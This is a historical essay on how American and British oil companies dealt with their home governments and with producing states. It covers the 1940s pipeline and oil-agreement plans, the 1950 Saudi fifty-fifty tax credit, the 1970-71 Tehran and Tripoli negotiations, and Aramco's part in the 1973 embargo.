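Ickes next proposed that the Corporation spend $160 million on a pipeline from the Persian Gulf to the Mediterranean. In return, the armed forces would get a billion barrels of oil at a 25 percent discount. Socal and Texaco would have kept their concession and gained a short route to Europe. This time the loudest opposition came from companies with no Saudi oil. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represented smaller producers, called the plan a "fascist approach", and an industry council that advised on the war effort called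 the pipeline unnecessary. Roosevelt shelved the plan in the spring of 1944, and the Corporation lapsed. Aramco's owners later built a pipeline themselves, after James Forrestal, a member of President Truman's cabinet, helped them get scarce steel pipe that oil companies at home also wanted.

The agreement with Britain also failed. In 1943 British companies produced 81 percent of the Middle East's oil and American companies 14 percent, and Washington wanted London to stop using its political power in the region to keep American companies out. The two governments signed a vague agreement on 8 August 1944. Ickes expected it to end arrangements like the Red Line Agreement of 1928, in which the owners of the Iraq Petroleum Company had promised not to seek oil separately in most of the former Ottoman Empire.

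The agreement also provided for an International Petroleum Commission, which would estimate world supply and demand and recommend how to match them. Its recommendations would not be binding, but American producers saw another attempt to bring their industry under government control. Roosevelt submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, but the Senate never acted on it. In 1945 Ickes and the British fuel minister, Emanuel Shinwell, signed a revised version in London, as TIME's *Oil Agreement* reported, but the Senate did not approve it either.

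Ickes's experts thought that for ten to fifteen years the Middle East could produce up to four times as much oil as it was likely to sell, so someone still had to decide how much to leave in the ground. The Senate investigators concluded that this decision fell to the international oil companies when the agreement failed.

### The merger of 1947

Socal and Texaco needed money and customers, and in March 1947 they agreed to sell 30 percent of Aramco to Exxon and 10 percent to Mobil. The buyers were partners in the Iraq Petroleum Company, so the deal broke the Red Line Agreement. Their French partner, CFP, threatened to sue, and the French government protested to Washington.

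Paul Nitze, a State Department official, proposed that either Exxon or Mobil sell its share of the Iraqi company to the other. He thought the seller could then join Aramco without breaking any promise to the French. When the department met the two companies that March, they said they had already rejected the idea. The department answered the French protests anyway, and Attorney General Tom Clark, who had seen the draft contracts, raised no objection to the merger. The government had made only a mild suggestion, but the companies rejected it without penalty and kept their diplomatic support.

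### The Saudi demand for half

By 1950 Ibn Saud had been asking Aramco for more money for two years, partly for public works and partly for his own luxurious household, according to TIME's *Foreign Trade Half Half*. His finance minister hired an American tax expert, John Greaney, to help get it. Venezuela had already won half the profits from its oil, and some of the companies paying it also owned shares of Aramco.

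On 4 November 1950, a Saudi royal decree imposed a 20 percent income tax on companies, though TIME reported that it would take half of Aramco's profits. A second decree, on 27 December, imposed a 50 percent tax on oil companies. Aramco protested that taxing it violated its 1933 concession, but accepted both taxes on 30 December. Together with the royalty, they would bring the Saudi government's share of the profits up to half.

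The State Department worried that Aramco's reluctance would harm relations with the king. George McGhee, an assistant secretary of state, had made a fortune in oil. Petrini describes him as the mediator who persuaded the Treasury to let American taxpayers absorb the cost. American Heritage gives Washington an even larger part, saying that the staff of the National Security Council devised the plan and that Wall Street lawyers drafted the Saudi tax law to fit the American tax code.

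Records from the following weeks suggest that the State Department probably had not designed the details. On 10 January 1951 Terry Duce of Aramco came to the department to explain the agreement. Funkhouser (1951) noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that it was still unclear how the two taxes worked, and that the department was anxious to get a copy. Two weeks later he wrote to McGhee about a lunch at which Aramco's executives would fill the remaining gaps in the department's knowledge. McGhee may well have helped gain the Treasury's acceptance of the plan, but he does not seem to have written it.

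### How the foreign tax credit worked

The king's decision to raise a tax instead of the royalty mattered a great deal. American law gave companies a credit for foreign income taxes, but it only let them deduct royalties from their taxable income as a business cost. A ruler who controls both the oil and the tax laws can collect the same money under either name. Ross therefore asks, in *Federal Income Tax Treatment of United States Oil Corporations*, whether the Saudi levies were income taxes at all.

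Some histories call the American rule a deduction, perhaps because officials at the time used the word loosely. Byroade (1953), in *Proposed Treasury Action on Auditing Aramco Tax Statements*, wrote that Saudi taxes could be deducted "from their U.S. tax", which describes a credit.

To see why the difference matters, suppose Aramco earns a profit of 100 before it pays either government, the royalty is 20, and the US tax rate is 50 percent. The royalty leaves 80 of taxable income, so the Treasury takes 40 and the company keeps 40. Now Riyadh adds an income tax of 30.

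| Illustrative case | Riyadh | US Treasury | Company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Royalty only | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Saudi tax of 30, with a credit | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Saudi tax of 30, with a deduction | 50 | 25 | 25 |

With a credit, the company calculates its American tax as before, at half of its taxable income of 80, and subtracts the 30 it has paid in Riyadh from the resulting 40. The Treasury loses 30 and the company loses nothing. With a deduction, the company subtracts the 30 from its taxable income first and pays half of the remaining 50. The Treasury and the company then lose 15 each. Calling the credit a deduction therefore implies that Aramco bore half of the increase in its payments to the king, when it could pass all of it on to the Treasury.

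### What Aramco paid in 1950 and 1951

Duce gave the State Department Aramco's figures for 1950 in strict confidence. The company subtracted $66 million in expenses and $6 million in US taxes from $292 million, which left $220 million to divide. Saudi Arabia's half was $110 million, which consisted of $58 million in royalties and rents, $8 million in duties, and $44 million from the two new income taxes.

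American Heritage reports that Aramco's payments to the U.S. Treasury fell from $50 million in 1949 to $6 million in 1950, while its payments to the Saudi king rose by the same $44 million. Other accounts date the change a year later, with Aramco paying the Treasury $50 million and Saudi Arabia $66 million in 1950, then $6 million and $110 million in 1951.

Duce's figures suggest that both versions present figures for a single year as if they covered two. The royalties, rents and duties he lists for 1950 add up to $66 million, and the new taxes bring that year's total to $110 million. The $50 million is therefore probably what Aramco would have owed the Treasury for 1950 without the credit. If so, the real case closely matches the example, because Aramco would have kept $110 million after expenses and payments to both governments, with or without the new taxes.

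The figures of $6 million and $110 million are a poor guide to 1951. Duce expected them to change significantly that year, because the royalty would fall from about 32 cents a barrel to 21. The king would still get his half, because a larger income tax would make up the difference, and Aramco could claim a credit for that tax against its U.S. taxes. Duce said that the Saudi laws had "virtually eliminated all U.S. taxes" on the company, though he added that Washington would still tax dividends and charge duty on imported oil.

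Riyadh at first took half of Aramco's profits after US taxes, but it soon wanted more. By 1952 it had issued a decree that ended this allowance for taxes paid abroad, according to the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Relations between the Arabian American Oil Company and the Saudi Arabian Government* (1952).

The arrangement also spread quickly, while Anglo-Iranian was losing its concession in Iran because it had been slow to offer the same terms. When the Iraq Petroleum Company offered Iraq half, a British diplomat complained that fifty-fifty had become a "sacred cow", according to TIME's *Iraq 50 50*. Gulf reorganized its company in Kuwait to qualify for the American tax credit. By February 1953 Byroade estimated that all these agreements were costing the Treasury about $200 million a year.

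### Secret aid, or a bill passed to the taxpayer?

Blum, who worked on the Senate investigation of the oil companies in the 1970s, describes the credit as disguised foreign aid in *The petroleum cartel* (2024). In his account, Washington wanted to prop up the Saudi government but did not want to ask Congress for aid to a regime hostile to Israel, so it let the oil companies treat their payments to the king as tax. On this reading, the US government used Aramco to send money to Riyadh.

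The best support for Blum comes from early 1953, when the Treasury was still auditing Aramco's return for 1950. The company had never needed a ruling in advance. Duce had expected it to file its return, list the Saudi taxes and wait. According to Byroade, the Treasury considered Aramco to be within the law, but its policy staff were "most reluctant" to take sole responsibility for the lost revenue and wanted the secretary to consult leaders of Congress first. Byroade asked whether the executive branch could settle the matter alone. The State Department's legal adviser thought it unwise to keep the Treasury from talking to Congress, but he wanted a quick decision, reached "as quietly as possible". *Proposed Treasury Action re Auditing Aramco Tax Statements* (Funkhouser and Eakens, 1953) records a meeting where officials agreed that ending the credit could endanger oil concessions and American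 investment abroad.

These officials clearly wanted to keep the arrangement and avoid a public debate about it. But their views two years after the deal don't prove that they or their predecessors had planned it as aid. Byroade also doubted that the Treasury could keep the money if it tried. Middle Eastern governments could force the companies to incorporate locally, which he thought would probably defeat any American ruling against the credit.

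Petrini thinks the deal served American diplomacy and protected the companies' profits, and that American taxpayers paid for both. This reading gives Aramco more of a motive of its own. The king was demanding money, and the credit let the company keep both its profits and his goodwill. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) records William Rountree, a department official, saying that the oil industry had established fifty-fifty for commercial reasons. He may have preferred not to dwell on the government's role.

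A third interpretation is that Aramco and the State Department were partners and neither used the other. *A Cooperative Venture*, a paper on their relationship from 1950 to 1955, calls it "mutual insurance", in which each protected the other against risk because they shared aims. That is a fair description of the two partners, but the taxpayers who paid for the arrangement had no say in it.

Petrini's reading fits the documents best. The demand came from the Saudi government, and American law already offered a tax credit that could cover it. Washington then chose to keep the credit because it wanted the king to have the money. Aramco did what the State Department hoped, but the department had not asked it to give up any profit. When Ickes asked the owners for something valuable in 1943, they refused.

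In January 1953 the State, Defense and Interior departments nevertheless told the National Security Council that American oil operations in the Middle East were "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy". They were trying to stop the criminal antitrust investigation, so they had reason to exaggerate. In the same paper they conceded that in many fields the government had no formal control over American business abroad and depended on "mutual confidence".

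The tax credit was still in force when Jimmy Carter was president. At that time, 85 percent of Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia counted as income tax, according to TIME's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties*, and Aramco's four American parent companies could use that tax to reduce their US taxes. The credits grew each time Saudi Arabia raised its oil price, which gave the companies one less reason to resist the increases.

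## The companies' price talks with Libya and the Gulf states, 1970–1971

American taxpayers paid for Aramco's settlement with the Saudi king in 1950. Twenty years later the exporting countries demanded more, and this time consumers in Europe and Japan paid most of the increase. Between September 1970 and April 1971, a group of oil companies settled the terms on which Libya and six Persian Gulf states would supply most of Western Europe's oil, and no European or Japanese government took part in the talks.

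The two sides bargained over the posted price and the tax rate. The market price, which buyers actually paid, had been falling for years because oil was plentiful. Petrini reports that the market price of light Saudi crude fell from $1.90 a barrel in 1954 to $1.25 in 1970.

### Libya and Occidental

In September 1969 army officers led by Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the king of Libya, a country that supplied about 30 percent of Europe's oil. Independent oil companies pumped nearly 70 percent of Libyan crude, and some had few wells elsewhere.

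The new government thought the companies had underpaid Libya for years. The Suez Canal had been closed since the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, so tankers from the Gulf had to sail around Africa, while Libyan oil only had to cross the Mediterranean. The journalist Anthony Sampson writes that the companies paid Libya nothing extra for this advantage. Exxon argued that if it paid more because the canal was closed, it would not be able to lower the price when the canal reopened.

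Early in 1970, Libya demanded a higher posted price and back payments dating to 1965. The companies refused. Then in May a tractor in southern Syria broke a pipeline that carried about 500,000 barrels of Saudi oil a day to the Mediterranean. Tanker rates soared, and Libyan oil became very hard to replace.

Libya now ordered companies to pump less, starting with Occidental Petroleum, an American independent with no other crude for its European refineries. *Empires of Energy* (Kuiken 2013) reports that Libya cut Occidental's output from 800,000 barrels a day to 500,000 and threatened to nationalize its property. In July Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon's chairman, Kenneth Jamieson, to sell him crude at cost so he could hold out. Jamieson offered it only at the normal price for outside buyers.

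Exxon had a commercial reason to refuse. Libya had enough foreign currency to keep up the cuts for a long time, so Exxon might have had to subsidize a competitor for years. But once Occidental gave in, Libya could demand the same terms from the other companies with wells there, including Exxon.

Occidental gave in on 4 September, and its tax rate rose from 50 to 58 percent. A spokesman said the company's profits would not fall, because its contracts let it charge European customers more.

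### The majors want to hold out

The American independents in the Oasis group, Shell's partners in Libya, settled next. The majors had more reason to resist, because they produced oil in many countries and expected any concession to spread. The chairmen of BP and Shell told the British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, that they would stand firm "at whatever cost locally". They were especially worried about the back payments, because if Libya could decide what the posted price should have been in 1965, every other host government could do the same.

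The majors met in New York on 25 September to form a common front, but the State Department objected. It feared that Libya would stop production altogether and that European governments would then make their own deals with Libya. If the majors refused to refine the oil from those deals, the Europeans might take over the refineries. A senior department official had telephoned the oil consultant Walter Levy for advice that morning, and Levy had made this argument about the refineries.

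American officials knew that a settlement would lead all the producing countries to demand the same deal, as Peter Flanigan, an economic adviser to President Nixon, wrote on 29 September. But he expected the companies to pass the cost on. Since Europe and Japan imported nearly all their oil and the United States only a small part, he thought the result would be "a competitive benefit to the United States".

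By 30 September Socal and Texaco, two of the companies most opposed to a settlement, had signed. Exxon, Mobil and BP followed. Shell held out until 16 October, although Libya had shut down all of Shell's production in the country.

The American majors had wanted to resist, but they gave way within days when their government objected. Occidental and the Oasis independents had already broken the companies' united front, and the majors could recover the new taxes from their customers, which they began to do in December. Petrini thinks the department's objection came as something of a relief to them. If so, the majors were not really acting as the government's instruments when they complied, because complying cost them little.

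### How each settlement raised the next demand

By mid-October Libya had won tax rates of 54 to 58 percent, depending on the company, and an increase of 30 cents a barrel in the posted price. The companies had agreed to the higher tax rates in place of back payments so that they could spread the cost over future oil. They announced the new posted prices themselves instead of signing an agreement, because they did not want to admit that host governments had a right to negotiate prices.

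Other governments ignored these distinctions. They saw that Libya had broken the fifty-fifty rule, and by the end of the year the Gulf states had a tax rate of 55 percent. According to GAO, they also got 9 cents more on the posted price. In December Venezuela raised its rate to 60 percent, and OPEC, the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries, called for a rate of 55 percent and higher posted prices in all its member states.

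On 2 January 1971 Libya demanded more. Its rates above 50 percent had been meant to make up for past underpayment, but now the Gulf states had 55 percent without any such claim. The Libyans therefore wanted their compensation on top of the new standard rate. Henry Schuler, who negotiated in Libya for the independent Bunker Hunt, saw that "this ratchet would go on interminably". In this pattern, which people in the industry called leapfrogging, the Gulf states would want whatever Libya won, and Libya would then want more than the Gulf states had.

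### The common front of January 1971

The companies decided that they could stop the leapfrogging only by settling with every exporting country at once. On 11 January majors and independents met in New York and drafted a joint message to OPEC, which they delivered on 16 January. They offered to raise posted prices under a five-year agreement, provided all the producing governments settled at the same time. Several companies from importing countries, including Japan's Arabian Oil, supported the message, but the French state company Elf stayed out.

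The American companies also needed an antitrust waiver to bargain as a bloc. On 13 January 1971 the Justice Department, which had cleared the Iranian consortium in 1954, granted one for the joint message and the common front. Less than four months earlier, the State Department had opposed a common front against Libya.

The independents wanted more than a joint message. On 8 January Occidental's president had warned that his company would need help if the majors expected it to stand firm. A week later fifteen companies signed the Libyan Producers' Agreement, which Judge Edward Weinfeld dates to 15 January in *Hunt v. Mobil Oil Corporation*. It worked as mutual insurance for three years. If Libya cut one company's production, the others would share the loss by supplying that company with replacement crude at tax-paid cost, according to a later opinion, *Hunt v. Mobil Oil Corp* (S.D.N.Y., 1978).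 Tax-paid cost is what a barrel costs its producer, including payments to the host government, with no profit added.

Suppose Libya cut a company's output by 100,000 barrels a day. Without insurance, the company would have to buy that much oil at the market price or leave its customers short. With insurance, it could keep its refineries running at close to its usual cost while it waited out the cut. Libya would lose the tax on those barrels and gain much less from threatening one company at a time. Hammer had asked for nearly the same thing in July. Exxon and the other majors now thought it was worth paying for, because Libya's settlement with Occidental had cost them more than the oil would have. Bunker Hunt later sued the majors over the agreement.

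The companies' chief executives met in New York to decide on strategy for the talks, while a committee called the London Policy Group followed events day to day. George Piercy of Exxon and Lord Strathalmond of BP led the negotiators. Together these men could make an offer on behalf of companies that supplied oil to much of the non-communist world, and no government or group of governments could make such an offer.

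### John Irwin and the split

The companies' joint front began to break up almost as soon as they announced it. Libya and Algeria denounced collective bargaining. The Shah of Iran and the Saudi oil minister, Zaki Yamani, wanted a separate agreement for the Gulf. They argued that moderate governments could not restrain radical ones, so the companies would get better terms by dealing with the moderates alone.

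In mid-January Nixon sent John Irwin, an under secretary of state, to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The Shah promised Irwin that the Gulf states would keep to a five-year agreement even if the companies later gave Libya more. According to Kuiken, Irwin and the American ambassador in Tehran, Douglas MacArthur II, accepted the Shah's plan for separate talks. This shocked the companies, which had just told OPEC that they would settle only with everyone at once.

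The State Department gave the companies a more optimistic account. An official told them that Irwin had warned the three rulers how seriously Washington would take any cut in Europe's oil supply, and that Irwin had called the companies' offer a reasonable basis for talks. The official added that the rulers' promises carried special weight because they had been made to a presidential envoy.

The department insisted it took no position on the substance of the talks. When the companies feared a breakdown at the end of January, it said it could not judge whether their offers were reasonable. It did stay neutral on prices, but Irwin had conceded the question of whether to hold one negotiation or two, which was also a matter of substance. The British government agreed with him. Britain was about to withdraw its forces from the Gulf and did not want to offend the Shah.

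Irwin probably hastened the split more than he caused it. The majors produced most of their oil in the Gulf and were inclined to accept separate talks if doing so brought stability there. The independents suspected that the majors were abandoning them to Libya. To hold the group together, the companies proposed "separate (but necessarily connected) discussions" and sent half their team to each set of talks.

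The companies hoped to link the talks through what they called the hinge. Saudi Arabia and Iraq shipped some of their oil by pipeline to the eastern Mediterranean, where it competed with Libya's. If the Gulf states agreed to a posted price for that oil too, the companies could hold Libya to a similar figure. But the Gulf states refused to discuss Mediterranean prices in Tehran. By the end of January, the independents had little left to rely on except the insurance agreement.

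### The terms at Tehran and Tripoli

On 3 February the Gulf states announced that they would set prices by law if the companies did not agree by the 15th, and would withhold oil from any company that refused to pay. The State Department urged the companies to keep talking. The companies and the Gulf states settled on 14 February, according to an arbitral award published by Trans-Lex, though Kuiken dates the signing to the next day.

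The Tehran agreement raised the basic posted price by 35 cents at once, with further increases of 5 cents plus 2.5 percent in June 1971 and again in 1973, 1974 and 1975. It made 55 percent the standard tax rate and abolished some small allowances that had reduced the companies' tax. In return, the companies got a promise of stable terms for five years and owed no back payments. Petrini puts the increase for light Iranian crude at almost 49 cents, probably because he includes the June increase and an adjustment for the quality of the oil. The companies had offered 15 cents, and OPEC had first asked for 54.

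An increase in the posted price cost the companies only part of its amount. By one calculation that Petrini cites, the taxable profit on a Gulf barrel in 1970 was about $1.33. At a tax rate of 50 percent, the host government took 67 cents of that in addition to its royalty. With a posted price 35 cents higher and a tax rate of 55 percent, the tax came to 93 cents. Each barrel therefore cost the company about 26 cents more than in early 1970, not counting the higher royalty and the lost allowances. Shell estimated that the seven majors earned 33 cents a barrel outside the Americas in 1970. If they had been unable to raise their own prices, the new terms would have taken most of that profit.

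Libya said at once that the Tehran terms did not meet even its minimum demands. A week after the signing, officials from Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Iraq came to help it negotiate, and Libya threatened that all four countries would cut off their oil. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had just promised in Tehran not to do this, but they too sold oil from Mediterranean ports, so they stood to gain if Libya got a better price.

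The companies settled with Libya on 2 April. The Tripoli agreement started from the Tehran terms and added a further rise in the posted price, a premium for Libya's low-sulfur oil, and temporary premiums for high tanker rates and the closure of the Suez Canal. The temporary premiums met Exxon's earlier objection because they could end when the canal reopened.

According to Kuiken, the companies' cost for a barrel of Libyan oil rose from $1.40 to $2.30 in six months. In his 2014 article, he calls these same figures the price of Libyan oil, but they are best read as the companies' cost including tax, not the posted price or the market price.

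### Overpowered, or protected by their customers?

Many histories, including the companies' own, present the talks as a defeat the companies could do little to prevent. Demand had caught up with supply, the Gulf states were threatening to withhold about three-quarters of Europe's oil, and the companies' home governments wanted a settlement. Petrini accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out the companies' interest in the outcome. In his view, they stopped fighting for low posted prices when they realized they could pass higher taxes on to consumers and restore their profits at the same time.

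The companies needed to restore their profits. Between 1963 and 1969, their gross profits from the main Middle Eastern producing countries fell from $1.7 billion to $1.6 billion while their output there doubled, so they earned about half as much on each barrel. In 1968 Shell's David Barran said that the industry could tolerate pressure from producing governments as long as it was free to raise its own prices.

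Pierre Desprairies, an executive at the French oil company Elf, said in 1972 that the two agreements had raised the prices of refined products in Europe by 50 to 100 percent. Elf competed with the majors, and high tanker rates must account for part of any increase. But if he was even roughly right, European consumers paid for much more than the new taxes agreed at Tehran.

Shell let Libya shut down its wells, and the companies would not have opened with an offer of 15 cents if they had been happy to pay 49. This resistance might seem to count against Petrini, but the companies fought hardest over costs that they could not pass on. They could not retroactively charge their 1965 customers more to cover back payments. They avoided a lump-sum payment in Libya by accepting a higher tax on future oil, and they conceded no back payments at Tehran.

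The Shah also proposed tying the posted price to the price of refined products, so that the companies would owe more tax if they charged their customers more. Piercy was alarmed and told Yamani that this would freeze the companies' profits at the "very depressed" level of 1969. The final agreement contained no such link.

The companies lost because oil was short and their governments did not support them, and since they were free to raise prices, they gave up a great deal without a longer fight. Petrini's evidence does not show that they wanted to lose, and he rejects the theory that they and Washington had planned the increases. The companies had wanted one lasting settlement, but they got two that already conflicted with each other.

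Industry insiders disagreed about how bad the defeat was. Schuler called Tehran an "unmitigated disaster", while Ian Skeet, a former Shell executive, thought it "by no means disastrous". Their views fit their companies' positions. Schuler's company, Bunker Hunt, depended on Libya and had relied on the united front, whereas Shell had oil in many countries.

No one represented consumers at the talks. In January 1972 oil companies from West Germany, Spain, Austria and Japan formed the Zurich Group to gain a say in the oil trade. In their founding document, the companies compared the two agreements to taxation without representation, but they mainly wanted to join the majors' arrangements, as American and French companies had done in Iran in 1954.

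### What the British government knew

Higher oil prices hurt British consumers, but BP and Shell brought home foreign earnings that the country badly needed. To weigh these interests, ministers needed to know what the companies could afford and how far they could resist, and they learned most of this from BP and Shell.

The "tea parties" with the heads of the two companies grew out of a 1958 review of oil policy that officials conducted with the companies' help. The meetings were supposed to give the government the companies' latest intelligence on the Middle East. They became less frequent under the Labour government of the late 1960s, some of whose advisers distrusted the companies. Edward Heath's Conservative government revived them in September 1970, the month Occidental settled.

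In 1968 the Labour minister of power, Richard Marsh, ordered another review and tried to keep it from the companies. They soon found out and decided to help. In April 1969 BP's planning committee noted that the ministry was drafting its papers in a way "basically favourable to BP". The final report was dated August 1970, a month before Occidental gave in to Libya. It concluded that the companies were unlikely to lose control of production soon and recommended almost no change in policy.

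The officials may have reached that view on their own, since many others were also surprised by how fast the companies lost ground. But BP's minutes show that the company tried to influence the review and thought it had succeeded.

In February 1971, as the Tehran talks ended, BP's chairman, Eric Drake, told Heath that oil supplies had become "a political problem for Governments, not a commercial problem for companies". The following month officials began another review, again by sending questions to BP and Shell. This time the companies disagreed. Barran wrote that power had shifted radically from consumers to producers, while Robert Belgrave of BP warned officials not to assume this. Few people in the government knew enough about oil to judge between them.

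Heath had set up Lord Rothschild's policy staff to give ministers better advice, but Rothschild had come from Shell and asked the company to lend him an oil specialist. Kuiken reports that Rothschild turned to Levy for a view from outside BP and Shell, though Levy also worked for major oil companies and wanted to keep his advice to the British government quiet.

A 1971 auction of North Sea drilling rights illustrated the risk of this dependence. BP and Shell had long argued that Britain had to keep taxes and regulation light to attract investment there. The government offered fifteen blocks and received 78 bids, which were far higher than officials had expected. The companies may have believed their advice, but they would also gain if the government followed it.

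By 1972 Rothschild wanted governments to take part in talks with the oil producers. The Foreign Office and the Department of Trade and Industry objected that this would make oil even more political. In January 1973 a committee of officials recommended leaving most of the bargaining to the companies. It said the government would need highly skilled staff to direct the companies, and that even then its judgment might be no better than theirs.

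## The Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974

On 23 May 1973 King Faisal of Saudi Arabia met Aramco officials in Geneva and threatened to nationalize the company's operations if the United States did not change its policy on Israel. Five months later he stopped all oil shipments to the United States. Aramco belonged mainly to four American companies, but it enforced the ban against their home country. A day after the ban began, the British prime minister asked BP and Shell to keep Britain fully supplied, and they refused.

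### The companies' campaign in Washington

Aramco's owners (Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Socal) began lobbying to change American policy in the same month as the king's threat. JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal’s Order* (1974), a news agency report on US Senate testimony, describes meetings with government officials soon after Geneva and confidential talks that Henry Kissinger requested.

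The campaign became public on 26 July, when Socal's chairman, Otto Miller, wrote to the company's employees and stockholders urging them to support "the aspirations of the Arab people". No major oil company had publicly taken the Arab side before. The letter drew heavy criticism, and a retraction followed.

On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Six days later the companies warned President Nixon in a letter that more military aid to Israel would have a "critical and adverse" effect on their relations with moderate Arab oil producers. Nixon apparently never answered. On 14 October American transport planes landed in Israel with military supplies. According to Kuiken, the air force had meant them to arrive at night, but bad weather changed the flight plans and they landed in daylight, when people could see them. On 19 October Nixon announced $2.2 billion in aid to Israel.

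A Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations, led by Frank Church of Idaho, later obtained internal company documents. Church said the companies had followed Faisal's instructions and reported back to him. At a closed hearing in June 1974, a subcommittee investigator called Aramco "an instrument of the Saudi Arabian government" in its attempts to influence American foreign policy.

The investigator had a good case. A company that obeys a government out of fear is still that government's instrument, and no major had published anything like Miller's letter before the king made his threat. The companies had their own reasons to want better relations between Washington and the Arab states, and they might have lobbied quietly without any threat. But it is hard to believe Miller would have annoyed so many of his stockholders and customers unprompted.

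It is much less clear that the lobbying achieved anything. Jerome Levinson, the subcommittee's chief counsel, said that American policy had become friendlier to the Arabs by 1974, but that the investigation had found no evidence that the companies had caused the change.

*Standard Oil Exposed by Rolling Stone*, a summary of the magazine's report on Socal's memos, claims that American oil companies were instrumental in bringing about the embargo. The Geneva meeting is poor evidence for this, because King Faisal threatened the companies there and they then urged Washington to avoid policies that might provoke him. Faisal also had people besides the companies to consult. Kuiken points to his meeting with the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, on 23 August as a sign that he had resolved to use oil as a weapon before the war began.

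### Aramco enforces the ban

On October 16, 1973, the Gulf states raised the posted price of oil by 70 percent, to $5.11 a barrel, without the companies' consent. The next day, Arab governments announced that they would cut production by 5 percent and keep cutting every month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967. These cuts left less oil for everyone. By the 20th, the Arab governments had also begun to ban shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they regarded as supporters of Israel. This ban was the embargo proper, and it restricted only where Arab oil could go.

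Aramco received its formal instructions on 21 October. The Saudis made the company certify that "each barrel went to its intended destination", its chief executive, Frank Jungers, recalled in his memoirs (quoted in Marine Link's *A History of U.S. Oil Export Controls*, 2014). The American-owned company set up a small group to document and verify every shipment, checking for the Saudi king that no customer passed Saudi oil on to Americans.

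How well the checks worked is uncertain. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004), a history based on Dutch government archives, mentions reports to the Dutch Foreign Ministry that nobody could control where a tanker went after it left an Arab port. Jungers's memory and these reports may both be right, since a certificate shows only where a company claims its oil went.

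Jungers also complied quickly with the production cuts, according to Time's *OIL*. Aramco had pumped 8.2 million barrels a day in September and hoped to reach 11 million the next year. Kuiken writes that the cut and the ban together stopped about a fifth of Saudi production by the end of October, citing the Federal Energy Administration's *U.S. Oil Companies and the Arab oil embargo* (1975), a study for the Church subcommittee. A fifth of September's output was about 1.6 million barrels a day.

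The lost output may not have been a large sacrifice for Aramco. W. W. Messick of Socal told the Senate investigators that the embargo had let Aramco "off the hook", because technical problems and late equipment deliveries would have forced it to cut production anyway. If he was right, the production cut is weak evidence of Aramco's obedience. Its compliance with the ban on shipments is far stronger evidence, because no technical problem would have led it to boycott its owners' home market.

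King Faisal gave Aramco precise instructions and could take away its concession if it ignored them. Washington had given it no comparable instructions, so Aramco does not seem to have disobeyed an American order by obeying the king. Sampson reports in *The Reckoning* that before the crisis some of the majors had told their governments that governments should decide who would go short of oil. The governments had discussed the question but could not agree.

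### Fuel for the American fleets

The Saudis made a secret exception for the American navy, which was running out of jet fuel for its aircraft carriers in Southeast Asia. With the king's tacit approval, Aramco loaded a tanker with jet fuel in Bahrain and had it meet a second ship far out at sea, according to Marine Link. The second ship then delivered the fuel to the Pacific fleet.

In January 1974 an arrangement to resume supplies to the Sixth and Seventh Fleets broke down. The Saudi oil minister, Zaki Yamani, told the American ambassador, James Akins, on the 21st. Akins (1974) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* that only three Saudis had known of the arrangement: the king, Yamani and Yamani's deputy, Prince Saud. Yamani had told Jungers about it in the prince's presence and asked him to transfer the oil outside the kingdom, so that no books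 in Saudi Arabia would show the deliveries.

Jungers then called in the oil ministry's staff in Dhahran, told them that Yamani had ordered fuel for the American fleet, and instructed them to handle the deliveries. They replied that no such order existed. One of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani, who denied giving it. Yamani summoned Jungers to Madrid, where Jungers admitted his mistake, but the deliveries had already stopped. Yamani told Akins that he would raise the matter with the king again "if I have time".

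Akins blamed the failure on Jungers's lack of political sense, but Jungers may have wanted the men who checked his shipments to know that he had permission. Aramco had to account to the ministry for every barrel, and it could have lost the concession if the wrong official had discovered a secret shipment to the American navy.

The ambassador was also annoyed that he heard the news from a Saudi minister. Aramco had not told the embassy about the decision, and he assumed that its parent companies had not told the State Department either. He thought it just conceivable that Aramco was trying to hide the breakdown and Jungers's part in it until the embargo ended. The embassy reported in another cable that day that Aramco's top executives might have known for more than a week.

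Yamani was not a neutral witness, since he had lied to his own staff about the order and had good reason to blame Jungers for what followed. The cable is therefore better evidence of Aramco's silence than of who ruined the arrangement. That silence mattered because the American navy was waiting for fuel, and the company that was supposed to supply it did not inform its own government. Even when Aramco did help the navy, it did so with the Saudi king's permission.

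### The meeting at Chequers

On 21 October, the day Aramco received its instructions, Edward Heath summoned Eric Drake of BP and Frank McFadzean of Shell to Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The Arab producers had classed Britain as a "friendly" country, so it was supposed to get as much oil as it had averaged in the first nine months of 1973. But the companies intended to spread the shortage evenly among all their customers. Heath could not easily spare any oil, because the coal miners had been limiting production since the summer in a pay dispute.

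Heath's officials had advised against asking BP and Shell for special treatment. On 12 October they warned ministers that such treatment would undermine both firms as international companies, cost Britain foreign earnings and invite retaliation against the firms' property abroad. Drake had told officials a week earlier that West Germany and other large consumers already feared that London and Washington would make their companies favor the home market. Heath himself had written to Nixon on 15 October that consuming countries must avoid "competitive national policies".

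The two fullest accounts of the meeting differ. Kuiken relies on a government note dated the next day. According to this note, Heath pointed out that BP and Shell handled many times more oil than Britain used, and asked whether it was "really impossible" to arrange for the country to get what it needed. The chairmen said they could do this only if the government took legal steps that let them claim force majeure, an event beyond a company's control that excuses it from a contract. Heath said he could not take such steps, because everyone would then know that Britain had put itself ahead of its partners.

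Sampson, who spoke to Drake afterwards, describes a rougher conversation. Heath insisted that the companies must not cut supplies to Britain. They replied that treating their foreign customers unfairly would risk expropriation. Heath grew especially angry with Drake and reminded him that the government owned half of BP. Drake, who had taken legal advice, said he could obey only if Heath told him which other countries should suffer, and he wanted the instructions in writing. Heath then backed down, and Drake called the dispute "the first showdown with the government that BP have had".

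Kuiken's account of the evening includes neither the written instructions nor the list of countries. Drake may have embellished the story for a journalist, and an official writing up the prime minister's evening may have left out its worst moments. But in both versions, the companies wanted a formal order they could show their other customers, and Heath would not give one.

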